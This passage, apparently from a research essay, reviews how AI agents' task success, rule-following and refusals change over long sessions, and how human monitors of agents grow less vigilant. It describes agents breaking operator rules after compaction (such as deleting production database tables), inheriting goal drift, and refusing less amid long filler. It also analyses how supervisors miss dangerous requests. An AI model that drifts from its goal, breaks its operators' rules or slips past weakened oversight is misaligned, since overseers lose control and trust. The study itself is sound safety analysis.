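Tests with more realistic work use longer tasks, but they again make it hard to compare like with like. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs altogether. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them.

| Time a person would need | Average success rate |
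|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% |

The decline stops at the longest durations, and the type of work explains much of this. On a scale that gives credit for partly finished tasks, scores for software work fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while scores for document processing barely moved, from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person equally long.

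Khanal and colleagues argue that reliability falls faster than it would if the risk of failure per step were constant. In one of their examples, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks, which take five minutes or less. They treat tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long as these, so they predict a success rate of 33%, and the observed rate was 22%. But a 30-minute task is at least six times as long as any of the shortest tasks. With a factor of six, the predicted rate falls to 19% and the apparent acceleration disappears. The model also did better on tasks of over two hours, succeeding on 34%, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline.

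Some of Khanal and colleagues' other results resemble Zhao's. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% of its runs on the longest. They interpret this as a sign that one error leads to another. It could equally mean that long tasks are harder from the start, either because their first subtasks are bigger or because there is more material to sort through. A failure before the end of the first subtask can't result from hours of accumulated history. The runs were also not very long by current standards, because the harness stopped every agent by step 70.

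*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, February 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison by keeping the instructions fixed and enlarging the environment. It adapted 15 office tasks, such as collecting final exam dates from course pages and emails and entering them in a spreadsheet. It then generated versions with more courses, messages and distractions, so that the material an agent would need to read grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model made 75 runs at each size.

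| Material in the environment (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 if risk per token were constant | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 96.0% | 96% | 72.0% |
| 32,000 | 84.0% | 85% | 60.0% |
| 64,000 | 65.3% | 72% | 52.0% |
| 128,000 | 34.0% | 52% | 38.7% |
| 256,000 | 14.7% | 27% | 21.3% |

Some of the fall from 96% to 15% is expected, because a longer list of courses has more exams to find and more entries to get right. The middle column shows how Opus 4.5 would do if its risk of error per token of material stayed the same as in the smallest environment. That constant risk, adding up over more material, would by itself account for most of the decline, and for nearly all of it up to 32,000 tokens.

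It is hard to say whether a constant risk could account for the rest of the decline, because the prediction depends on just three failures in 75 short runs. If the model's true success rate in the smallest environment were 93%, the prediction at 128,000 tokens would be 31%, slightly below what Zeng and colleagues observed. The largest environment also exceeded the 200,000 tokens that Opus 4.5 could read at once, so the harness dropped the oldest material. GPT-5.2 declined far more slowly than a constant risk would predict, perhaps because it nearly always failed some tasks and nearly always solved others.

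The logs show stronger signs of degradation than the scores do. Once the environment passed 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls most models made stopped rising, so they searched a shrinking share of it. They also lost track of instructions and altered small facts when copying them. Zeng and colleagues rarely saw these failures in short contexts. An agent that stops searching too early is doing more than repeating the same kind of mistake over more steps.

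### How far context rot has shrunk

These results come from models that were at or near the frontier at the start of 2026, and long-context performance has improved quickly since. OpenAI's MRCR test, a common measure of that performance, places eight near-identical requests in a very long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the response to one of them. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported scores at the upper end of the test, close to a million tokens, of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

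Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported scores of 96.3% between 512,000 and a million tokens and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 73.8% and 91.5% in the same ranges. In the longest range, the failure rate of OpenAI's models fell from about 63% in March to under 4% in September. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" a long-standing problem.

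That seems fair for finding a passage in a long text, but reasoning over the whole text is harder. In the GraphWalks test, a model receives a long list of connections between points and must work out which points it can reach in a given number of moves. According to Agentpedia, a website that summarised the results Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. The decline shrank from about 18 points in the older model to 12 in the newer one. Some of the remaining decline may be due to the larger graph rather than the longer text.

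Models can perform worse on harder tasks even when the length stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in other ways. Models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on the easier versions, but performance "uniformly crashes" as the difficulty increases. An agent that can do a simple search of a long context may therefore still make errors when it has to combine many pieces of that context.

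OpenAI's product changes suggest that long sessions still cause problems that a retrieval score doesn't measure. The company says that each compaction can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed, and it now lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier contexts in Codex. It also says that earlier models sometimes mistook a user's correction for a new goal and dropped the original request, and that Astra does this less. It gives no figures for how either problem changes during a session.

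A model that answers one question about a million tokens almost perfectly may still be less reliable at its four-hundredth action than at its fourth, because by then it is working from its own earlier decisions rather than a text somebody else prepared. This would not be especially difficult to measure in current agents. Zhao recommends building tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps, and recording both whether each run is still correct at a fixed point and whether it finishes. The method does not require running every problem at both lengths. When Zhao randomly split the arithmetic problems in half and used one half at each length, a standard test detected the effect in all 200 splits of one experiment's data and in 76% of the splits of another's.

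## Do a model's safety rules and refusals weaken in long sessions?

Some models follow their rules less reliably as a session grows, and the best-established cause is a summary of the earlier session that leaves a rule out. When the rule is still in the context, a few models abandon minor rules within 25 turns, while others keep every rule. As sessions grow, refusals of harmful requests have become more common in some tests and less common in others. Most of the detailed measurements come from models that have since been replaced.

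An agent can break a rule without making a mistake in the task. Suppose the engineer tells the agent in the morning never to touch the production database, the live one that customers use, and in the afternoon the agent migrates that database flawlessly. A test that checks only whether the migration works would count this as a success, so error rates per step are a poor measure of whether an agent follows its rules.

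The source of a rule also matters. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as help with fraud, and that training is stored in the network's fixed weights. The rule about the production database exists only as text in the context, and an agent might stop following it for any of three reasons. If later text outweighs the rule, compliance should decline gradually. If compaction removes the rule, compliance should drop suddenly afterward. If the agent copies its own earlier actions, the first violation should be followed by a run of others.

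### An early instruction among later text

The operator's instructions take up a share of the context that approaches zero as the session grows. Instructions of 1,000 tokens make up 10% of a 10,000-token context but only 0.2% of a 500,000-token one. This does not prove that their influence shrinks too, because models do not spread their attention evenly over the text. If they did, GPT-6 Astra could not find one particular reply in a conversation of nearly a million tokens. Rivasseau (2025), in *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models*, concludes from the shrinking share that the influence must shrink as well, but did not run an experiment.

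*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested twelve models on a scripted debugging session. At the second turn, the model read a policy file with eight rules about how to write its replies. Three rules required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against each rule. Gamage ran 4,416 trials, usually 30 for each combination of model, length and set-up.

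Gamage's main finding is that models obey prohibitions less as a session goes on but keep following requirements. Compliance fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, but those figures cover only the prohibition on bullet points in one model, Mistral Large 3. Gamage recorded results for each rule in four models. One of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, broke no rules in the basic set-up. The table shows how often the other three obeyed each rule at turns 5 and 25.

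| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
| Never use "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
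| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% |

Most of the prohibitions held almost perfectly, and Nemotron became much better at following the requirements as the session went on. The most fragile rule in the policy file was also partly a requirement: "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points". Models tend to use bullet points in incident reports, so these results might show only that a rule weakens when it opposes a strong habit. Gamage argues that a rule against revealing passwords has the same form and could decay in the same way, but did not test such a rule.

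The share of reports that broke at least one rule was higher at turn 25 than at turn 5 for seven of the twelve models, lower for three and unchanged for two. It rose from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 16% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4, while it fell from 10% to 3% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every report at every length, so its share could not rise.

Gamage attributes the decline to the model attending less to the policy as text builds up. One of the experiments makes it doubtful that the volume of text alone is responsible. Giving the models 20 extra tools for managing cloud services added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions to the context, and most models then broke more rules early in the session. For Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gamage also tried somewhat longer descriptions of 20 monitoring tools unrelated to cloud operations. Gamage estimates that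 these caused none of the increase seen with the cloud tools in Llama and 38% of it in Gemini. If volume alone were the cause, the longer descriptions should have increased rule-breaking at least as much. As in the arithmetic experiments, the content of the added text seems to matter more than its length.

None of Gamage's sessions went much beyond 35,000 tokens, about half the length of the median prompt in the Copilot data. They provide little evidence about a full day's work, during which a rule might weaken further, or might not weaken at all in a newer model.

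### The pull of earlier conduct

Nemotron's improvement suggests another explanation. Once a model has written the incident number in a few replies, its context contains examples of replies with the number, and language models tend to continue patterns. Leaving out bullet points creates no such visible example, but if the model uses them once, it may copy that reply later. Gamage acknowledges that this could explain some of the difference between requirements and prohibitions, and that a violation at turn 10 might lead to another at turn 16. Separating the two explanations would require giving a model a long history in which every earlier reply followed the instructions perfectly.

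Research on goal drift, in which an agent gradually starts to pursue something other than its assigned goal, comes close to that experiment. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The operator's standing instructions, given in the system prompt at the start of the context, were to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging the models to invest in environmentally friendly companies. The drift score ranged from 0, with all the money in stocks that fitted the goal, to 1, with all of it in stocks that did not. Every model except the old GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very close to 0 over 30 steps, which suggests that a clear central goal does not fade that quickly.

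Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal, and let them manage the fund for ten more steps. The instructions at the top had not changed. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that answers without extended reasoning drifted further. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the original goal. This could also happen in ordinary work when an agent takes over a session from a weaker one.

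A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each model spent 15 steps maximising profit, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make lowering emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept maximising profit. With extended reasoning, Claude usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably.

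In some of the tests the models named the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks they had inherited, so not all of this drift comes from losing sight of the goal. GPT-5-mini did this until the system prompt stated that the goal also covered existing holdings. The setting also made a large difference. When the models ranked patients in a simulated emergency room, most recovered from inherited drift, and only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably in the version with pressure from other people.

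Menon and colleagues also could not predict later drift from a short test of whether a model obeys its operator. When the system prompt and a user's message gave contradictory goals at the start, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the most prone to drift later. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, but it readily adopted a new goal in the test with its own history.

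If agents copy their own earlier behavior, a long session in which the agent has behaved well should be fairly safe, because it has hundreds of good examples to follow. The risk would rise after the first violation, particularly if nobody noticed and corrected it.

### A rule that disappears in a summary

Compaction can remove both the rule and the good examples. Suppose the engineer types the rule about the production database at the start, and the agent then works on a test copy for 300 steps. Obeying the rule leaves no trace in the work, since no file records that the agent didn't open the production database. When the harness compacts the session, the summary lists the 14 tables that the agent has converted, the two tests that still fail and the next task, which is to delete the old tables. It omits the rule, which hasn't come up for hours. Ten steps later the agent finds the address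 of the production database in a configuration file and deletes the old tables there as well. It breaks the rule because its context no longer contains it, not because it decided to overrule the engineer.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models in nine scenarios in which a rule appeared early, routine work followed, and the user then asked for something the rule forbade. With the full history in context, no model broke the rule. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. When they were never given the rule, they took the same action in 47% of runs, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's protection.

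The violations occurred where the summary had lost the rule. Chen had three other models judge, by majority vote, whether the rule had survived in 81 of the compacted contexts. The agents broke the rule in none of the 18 contexts where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it had not. In a separate test, GLM-5.1's violation rate rose from zero to 60% when Chen supplied a summary without the rule, and returned to zero when Chen put the rule back in.

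How much a lost rule matters depends on whether the model's training would stop it anyway.

| What the rule prohibited | Violations in 21 runs after compaction |
|---|---|
| Emails in languages other than English | 14 |
| Emails to people outside the company | 13 |
| Purchases over $100 | 9 |
| Status reports by email | 9 |
| Database commands outside one region | 7 |
| Deleting data in the production database | 3 |
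| Reading a secret access key | 2 |
| Revealing a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Switching off security logs | 0 |

Deleting production data was fairly rare even when the rule was gone, presumably because training has taught models to avoid it. But "never touch the production database" also covers actions that seem harmless, such as adding an index to speed up a search. Training does little to discourage those, so I expect this part of the rule to be about as fragile as the rule on database regions.

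Chen's figure of 30% is probably too high for a single compaction in real work, because the summaries were extremely short. When Chen shortened the summaries from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Compaction in Copilot usually leaves thousands of words. But long sessions go through many compactions, and in Chen's tests violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. If each compaction had a 90% chance of keeping a rule, the rule would have a 66% chance of surviving four compactions, a 35% chance of surviving ten, and a 1.5% chance of surviving the forty that the most extreme Copilot sessions went through. The risk of losing the rule would be the same at each compaction, but the average risk of a violation at each step would keep rising because lost rules don't come back.

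After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none. Much of the difference between models depends on which model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, though each figure comes from only 15 runs.

The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule was given. Compaction had no effect on rules in the system message, which harnesses often leave intact. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the user gave the rule during the conversation, and by 33 points when it came from a file or another tool. The search feature that OpenAI added for Astra may not help, because an agent that has lost all trace of a rule has little reason to search for it.

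### Refusals that rise as well as fall

Summarizing a session can't delete a refusal that comes from training, but a long context might still affect it. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of requests that take several tool calls, along with harmless tasks for comparison. They added up to 200,000 tokens of filler: random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles on the subject of the task, or descriptions of other tasks.

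Hadeliya and colleagues added random filler after the request and found that GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to their abstract, but only to half the original rate according to their results. GPT-5 refused at nearly the same rate at every length. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with up to 50,000 tokens of filler, then more as it approached its context limit.

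These changes are hard to interpret as gains or losses in safety because the models also became less competent. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of its refusals had a cause other than safety training. Grok refused less, but with 200,000 tokens of filler it could not complete even the harmless tasks. Both models ended up doing less of the harmful work than they had without filler. Only DeepSeek did somewhat more of it, at moderate lengths, when it refused less often.

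The type and position of the filler affected how well the models performed. Fiction reduced GPT-4.1-nano's performance the least, and descriptions of other tasks reduced it the most. Filler before the request did less harm than filler after it. The refusal rates above come from tests with the filler after the request, which is the less realistic order because a new request in a real session follows a long history.

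### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later. This is important evidence because it is a developer's account of its own product in use, but OpenAI did not report how often the safeguards fail.

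Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. If that estimate is right, training can largely prevent the decline. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported further gains in long conversations, with safe responses improving by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others, but it does not give the rates before and after.

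The newer work also shows that a long history can make a model safer. A question that looks innocent by itself may call for caution if the person described a plan to hurt someone an hour earlier, but a model can only take that plan into account if the earlier message still influences it. OpenAI now has a model write short safety notes specifically to carry such information into later conversations. The summaries in Chen's experiments failed to preserve this kind of information.

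OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) addresses this question most directly for agents. It reports that the company's models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", meaning long runs of autonomous work, and that training a model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, describes GPT-6 Astra as generally better than earlier models at staying coherent during long tasks. Neither document gives figures by length of run, and a correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

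Anthropic's 2026 system cards report little change between successive models in conversations of several turns. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8, and that safety instructions in the system prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic found it about as good as Mythos 5 over several turns. These comparisons don't show whether a model's safety rules weaken during a session, because a new model could match its predecessor even if both followed their rules less reliably at the fiftieth turn than at the fifth.

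## Does a person's detection of rare problems fall during a watch?

People who watch for rare signals usually catch fewer of them as the watch goes on, and most of the decline comes within the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and after more than 75 years of experiments they still disagree about its cause. Recent studies suggest that watchers become less willing to raise an alarm and more prone to lapses of attention, but largely keep their ability to recognise a signal. The decline is well established for lights, lines and tones, but less consistent when people have to judge what something means, as an engineer does when reading an agent's commands.

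### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British aircrews searched for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, even though they were well trained and had every reason to do the job properly. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mackworth imitated the radar's sweep with a thin clock hand that moved in regular steps against a white background. Occasionally the hand made a double jump, which the observer had to report.

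Mackworth published the results in 1948. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies review about tank crews, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, add that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

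Later experiments found much the same curve. At least half of the eventual loss in detection usually comes in the first 15 minutes, and the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, though in very demanding tasks it can begin almost at once. In an early review, *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner judged the loss to be small for simple visual signals. The smooth curve is an average over many people, and Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individuals seldom follow it closely.

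If an engineer's attention followed this curve, the miss rate would rise before mid-morning and then stay roughly level until evening. Someone comparing the morning with the afternoon could easily overlook the decline. The curve doesn't rule out a further loss over a full working day, because Mackworth's sessions ended after two hours and many recent ones last less than twenty minutes.

### Three ways to miss more signals

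The detection rate alone does not show why detection is falling. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) recommends using signal detection theory for this problem. In this theory, a person makes each judgement by comparing the evidence with a cutoff. Dangerous requests look more suspicious on average than harmless ones, but some harmless requests look more suspicious than some dangerous ones.

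Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive *c* means that the monitor leans towards letting things through. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate *H*, the share of dangerous requests that the monitor objects to, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of harmless requests that the monitor objects to:

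*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area to its left. For example, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(10%) is −1.28.

Suppose that at nine o'clock the engineer objects to 80% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones, and an hour later to 65% and 5%. The miss rate has risen from 20% to 35%, mainly because the engineer has become less willing to object (*c* has risen from 0.22 to 0.63). The engineer can still tell dangerous requests from harmless ones almost as well as before (*d*′ has fallen only from 2.12 to 2.03).

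The same fall in hits could come about in other ways.

| | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, mainly less willing to object | 65% | 5% | 2.03 | 0.63 |
| Later, only less sensitive | 65% | 20% | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| Later, not attending to 19% of requests | 65% | 8% | 1.78 | 0.51 |

An engineer who lost only sensitivity would raise more false alarms, because harmless requests would look more like dangerous ones. In the last row, the engineer judges requests as well and as strictly as at the start, but about one in five goes through unread. Hits and false alarms both fall by 19% of their former values, so the formulas misleadingly return a lower *d*′ and a higher *c*. Klein and Feltmate make the same point about lapses in general, noting that a stretch with no responses at all is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion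 combined with a loss of sensitivity.

### The dispute over lost sensitivity

Psychologists began applying signal detection theory to vigilance in the early 1960s and immediately disagreed. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers adopt a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a different task, concluded that sensitivity falls. By the late 1970s most of the evidence favoured Broadbent and Gregory. Klein and Feltmate recount a 1977 review by John Swets, one of the theory's developers, who found that watchers consistently became stricter. Losses of sensitivity were uncommon, and the significant ones were about 20%. Raja Parasuraman then argued that these losses occurred only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

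In 1995 See and colleagues reached a very different conclusion. They combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell during the watch in the great majority, with an average effect of 0.71. To compare studies that used different scales, they divided the change in sensitivity between the first and last periods of each watch by a measure of the unexplained variation in the scores, so 0.71 is not the fall in *d*′ itself. An effect of that size is substantial by the standards of psychology, but converting it into a number of missed signals requires more information.

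Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this evidence in 2016, arguing that a stricter criterion can easily look like lost sensitivity when false alarms are very rare. Suppose a watcher first catches 90% of signals and raises a false alarm at one harmless event in a thousand. Later the watcher becomes more cautious, catching 75% of signals and raising a false alarm at one harmless event in ten thousand. The watcher's true sensitivity, *d*′, stays at about 4.4. But if each period contains only 200 harmless events, the researcher will probably record no false alarms in either. Because *z*(0) is infinite, the researcher has to replace the zeros, and will use the same small number for both periods. The calculated *d*′ then drops by 0.6.

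Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words and respond to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, the other words all named ordinary objects, which hardly anyone would mistake for a target. For a second group, some of the other words were lures that named creatures without four legs, and these were as common as the targets. When the researchers counted all the words, sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups. The lures, however, had caused enough false alarms for the false-alarm rate to fall visibly. When the researchers compared only the targets with the lures, they found a stricter criterion for responding and no loss of sensitivity.

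Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* that very low false-alarm rates distort measures of the criterion as well as of sensitivity, since both come from the same model. They are right about this, as in the example above the calculated *c* would rise by only 0.3, about half the real change. They concluded that rare false alarms do not justify dismissing a loss of sensitivity, and that Thomson and colleagues had used an unsuitable task and neglected decades of earlier work. They also defended the 1995 analysis as robust.

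This reply is a better defence of the possibility of a sensitivity loss than of the evidence for one, because many of the studies behind the 0.71 are hard to interpret if rare false alarms distort both measures. Fraulini and colleagues note that the decline also appears with *A*′, another common measure of sensitivity, which researchers often describe as free of such assumptions. But Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which *A*′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity stays the same. They accept that an apparent loss can be an artefact, but think it unwarranted to reject sensitivity losses in every kind of watch.

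### Separating the causes with a curve

Two numbers, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, are too few to work out how sensitive, strict and inattentive a watcher is. Researchers can learn more by varying how obvious the signals are and plotting how often the watcher raises an alarm at each level, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Alarms raised at random lift the bottom of the curve, and lapses lower the top, because an inattentive watcher misses even obvious signals.

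The same method would work for an engineer supervising an agent. A researcher could plant errors that range from doubtful to blatant. An engineer who had started to need stronger evidence before stopping a command would let more doubtful ones through but would still stop one that erased the whole database, while an engineer who had stopped reading would approve both kinds.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, by McCarley and Yamani, used psychometric curves to study 99 young adults who spent 20 minutes judging the gap between two dots. From the first four minutes to the last four, their criterion became stricter, their sensitivity fell and their lapses increased.

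Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, then reanalysed data from 553 people who had done a different task. Criterion and lapses changed clearly, but sensitivity did not. The researchers suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to remember what gap to look for, and that this memory became less accurate. In the other task, people looked for an arrow that was out of line with its neighbours, so the arrows they had to compare it with were always on the screen.

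That explanation would matter for engineers supervising agents, who have to remember the goal and the rules, but later results weaken it. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, repeated the work online with groups of 102 and 192 people and found no strong evidence for or against a loss of sensitivity. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, again had participants judge whether the gap between two marks exceeded a set size, this time with 356 people. They added moving visual noise and a forced pace of 40 judgements a minute, which should encourage a loss of sensitivity, but found decisive evidence against one. They also reanalysed data from an earlier study and attributed its apparent loss to a badly specified model.

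Several of these studies come from overlapping groups of researchers, so independent results are valuable. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) had people label every image in a stream as short or long, so a missing answer could not be mistaken for a judgement that nothing was wrong. The criterion rose over time and *d*′ did not change significantly. People also skipped more images as time went on, but these omissions did not cause the change in criterion. Inattention is harder to detect when an engineer has to click "approve" or "deny" for every request, because an inattentive click on "approve" looks the same in the log as a considered one.

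Some recent work still reports a loss of sensitivity. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) describes an 18-minute task in which *d*′ fell between the first and last blocks, on average by slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual changes. Relative to the standard deviation, the fall was less than half as large with periodic feedback. These figures come from hit and false-alarm rates alone, so lapses could have produced some or all of the fall, as with the engineer who left a fifth of requests unread.

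There is good evidence that monitors adopt a stricter criterion for reporting problems and lapse more often as a watch goes on. A general loss of sensitivity is doubtful, though it remains possible in tasks where the signals are unusually hard to see or remember. This is more encouraging for engineers than the older view, because changing someone's willingness to object is probably easier than restoring a lost ability.

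### Exhaustion, boredom and expectation

The theory of depleted resources holds that watching is hard work that uses up mental capacity faster than people can replenish it. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) defended this view in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, using measures of workload and stress. Fraulini and colleagues also cite evidence that blood flows more slowly in parts of the brain as a watch continues, and that it slows more when people have to hold a standard in memory.

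In theories of understimulation, by contrast, detection falls because very little happens. Bored watchers make less effort, and their minds wander to something more interesting. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people did better when a second task or more variety made the work more demanding. According to a related theory, people keep the same mental capacity throughout but become worse at directing it to the task. In another, they keep weighing the value of watching against the value of thinking about something else.

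McCarley and colleagues argue that their 2026 results count against the depletion theory, because depleted watchers should lose sensitivity. This is a strong objection to the usual form of the theory. But exhaustion might instead cause more frequent lapses, in which case stable sensitivity between lapses would not refute the theory. Understimulation also explains lapses, so the curves alone can't be used to tell whether watchers are exhausted or bored. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for the evidence, but they point to new studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance.

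People may start a watch expecting more signals than they get, and adjust as they learn how rare the signals are. This could explain the stricter criterion without exhaustion or boredom. Klein and Feltmate describe the psychologist Angus Craig's analysis of 30 studies, which found that watchers tend to begin by raising more alarms than there are signals, then cut back until the numbers roughly match. Baddeley and Colquhoun ran an experiment in which between 2% and 36% of displays contained a signal. The criterion rose more during the watch when signals were rarer, while sensitivity did not change.

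This learning can be reasonable, depending on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the worked case, as *c* rises, the engineer goes from objecting when the evidence is about 1.6 times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a harmless one to objecting only when it is about 3.6 times as likely. Suppose one request in a hundred is dangerous. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 99, as calculated earlier, so the change is an improvement, though the engineer still objects too readily. If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 2, and the engineer has gone from slightly too strict with the agent to too lenient.

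The cause also determines which remedy is likely to help.

| What has changed | How it would show | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to object | The monitor lets doubtful errors through and raises fewer false alarms, but still stops blatant errors | Feedback, planted errors, and clear instructions about the cost of a miss |
| Attention | The monitor approves even blatant errors | Breaks, interruptions and more varied work |
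| Sensitivity | The monitor confuses doubtful errors with normal work and may raise more false alarms | Clearer displays, a slower pace and less to remember |

A company that misidentified the cause could easily waste its effort. For example, making the agent's requests clearer would do little to help an engineer who wasn't reading them.

### Minutes or judgements

Most of these experiments can't separate the effect of time from that of the number of judgements, because events arrive at a fixed rate and the two increase together. At 40 events a minute, a person in the laboratory makes 480 judgements in twelve minutes, about as many as the engineer makes in an eight-hour day.

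Some evidence suggests that the rate of events affects detection. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection is worse, and usually declines more sharply, when events come faster, even if the same share of events are signals at both speeds. In an experiment by Parasuraman, people listened for a slightly louder tone among identical ones. Their sensitivity fell during the watch when the tones came 30 times a minute but not when they came 15 times a minute.

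This fits the view that the number of requests wears people down, not the number of hours. But a faster pace also leaves less time to think about each event and fewer chances to rest between events. A cleaner experiment would vary only the length of the watch, keeping the number of decisions and the time for each the same.

### Judging meaning

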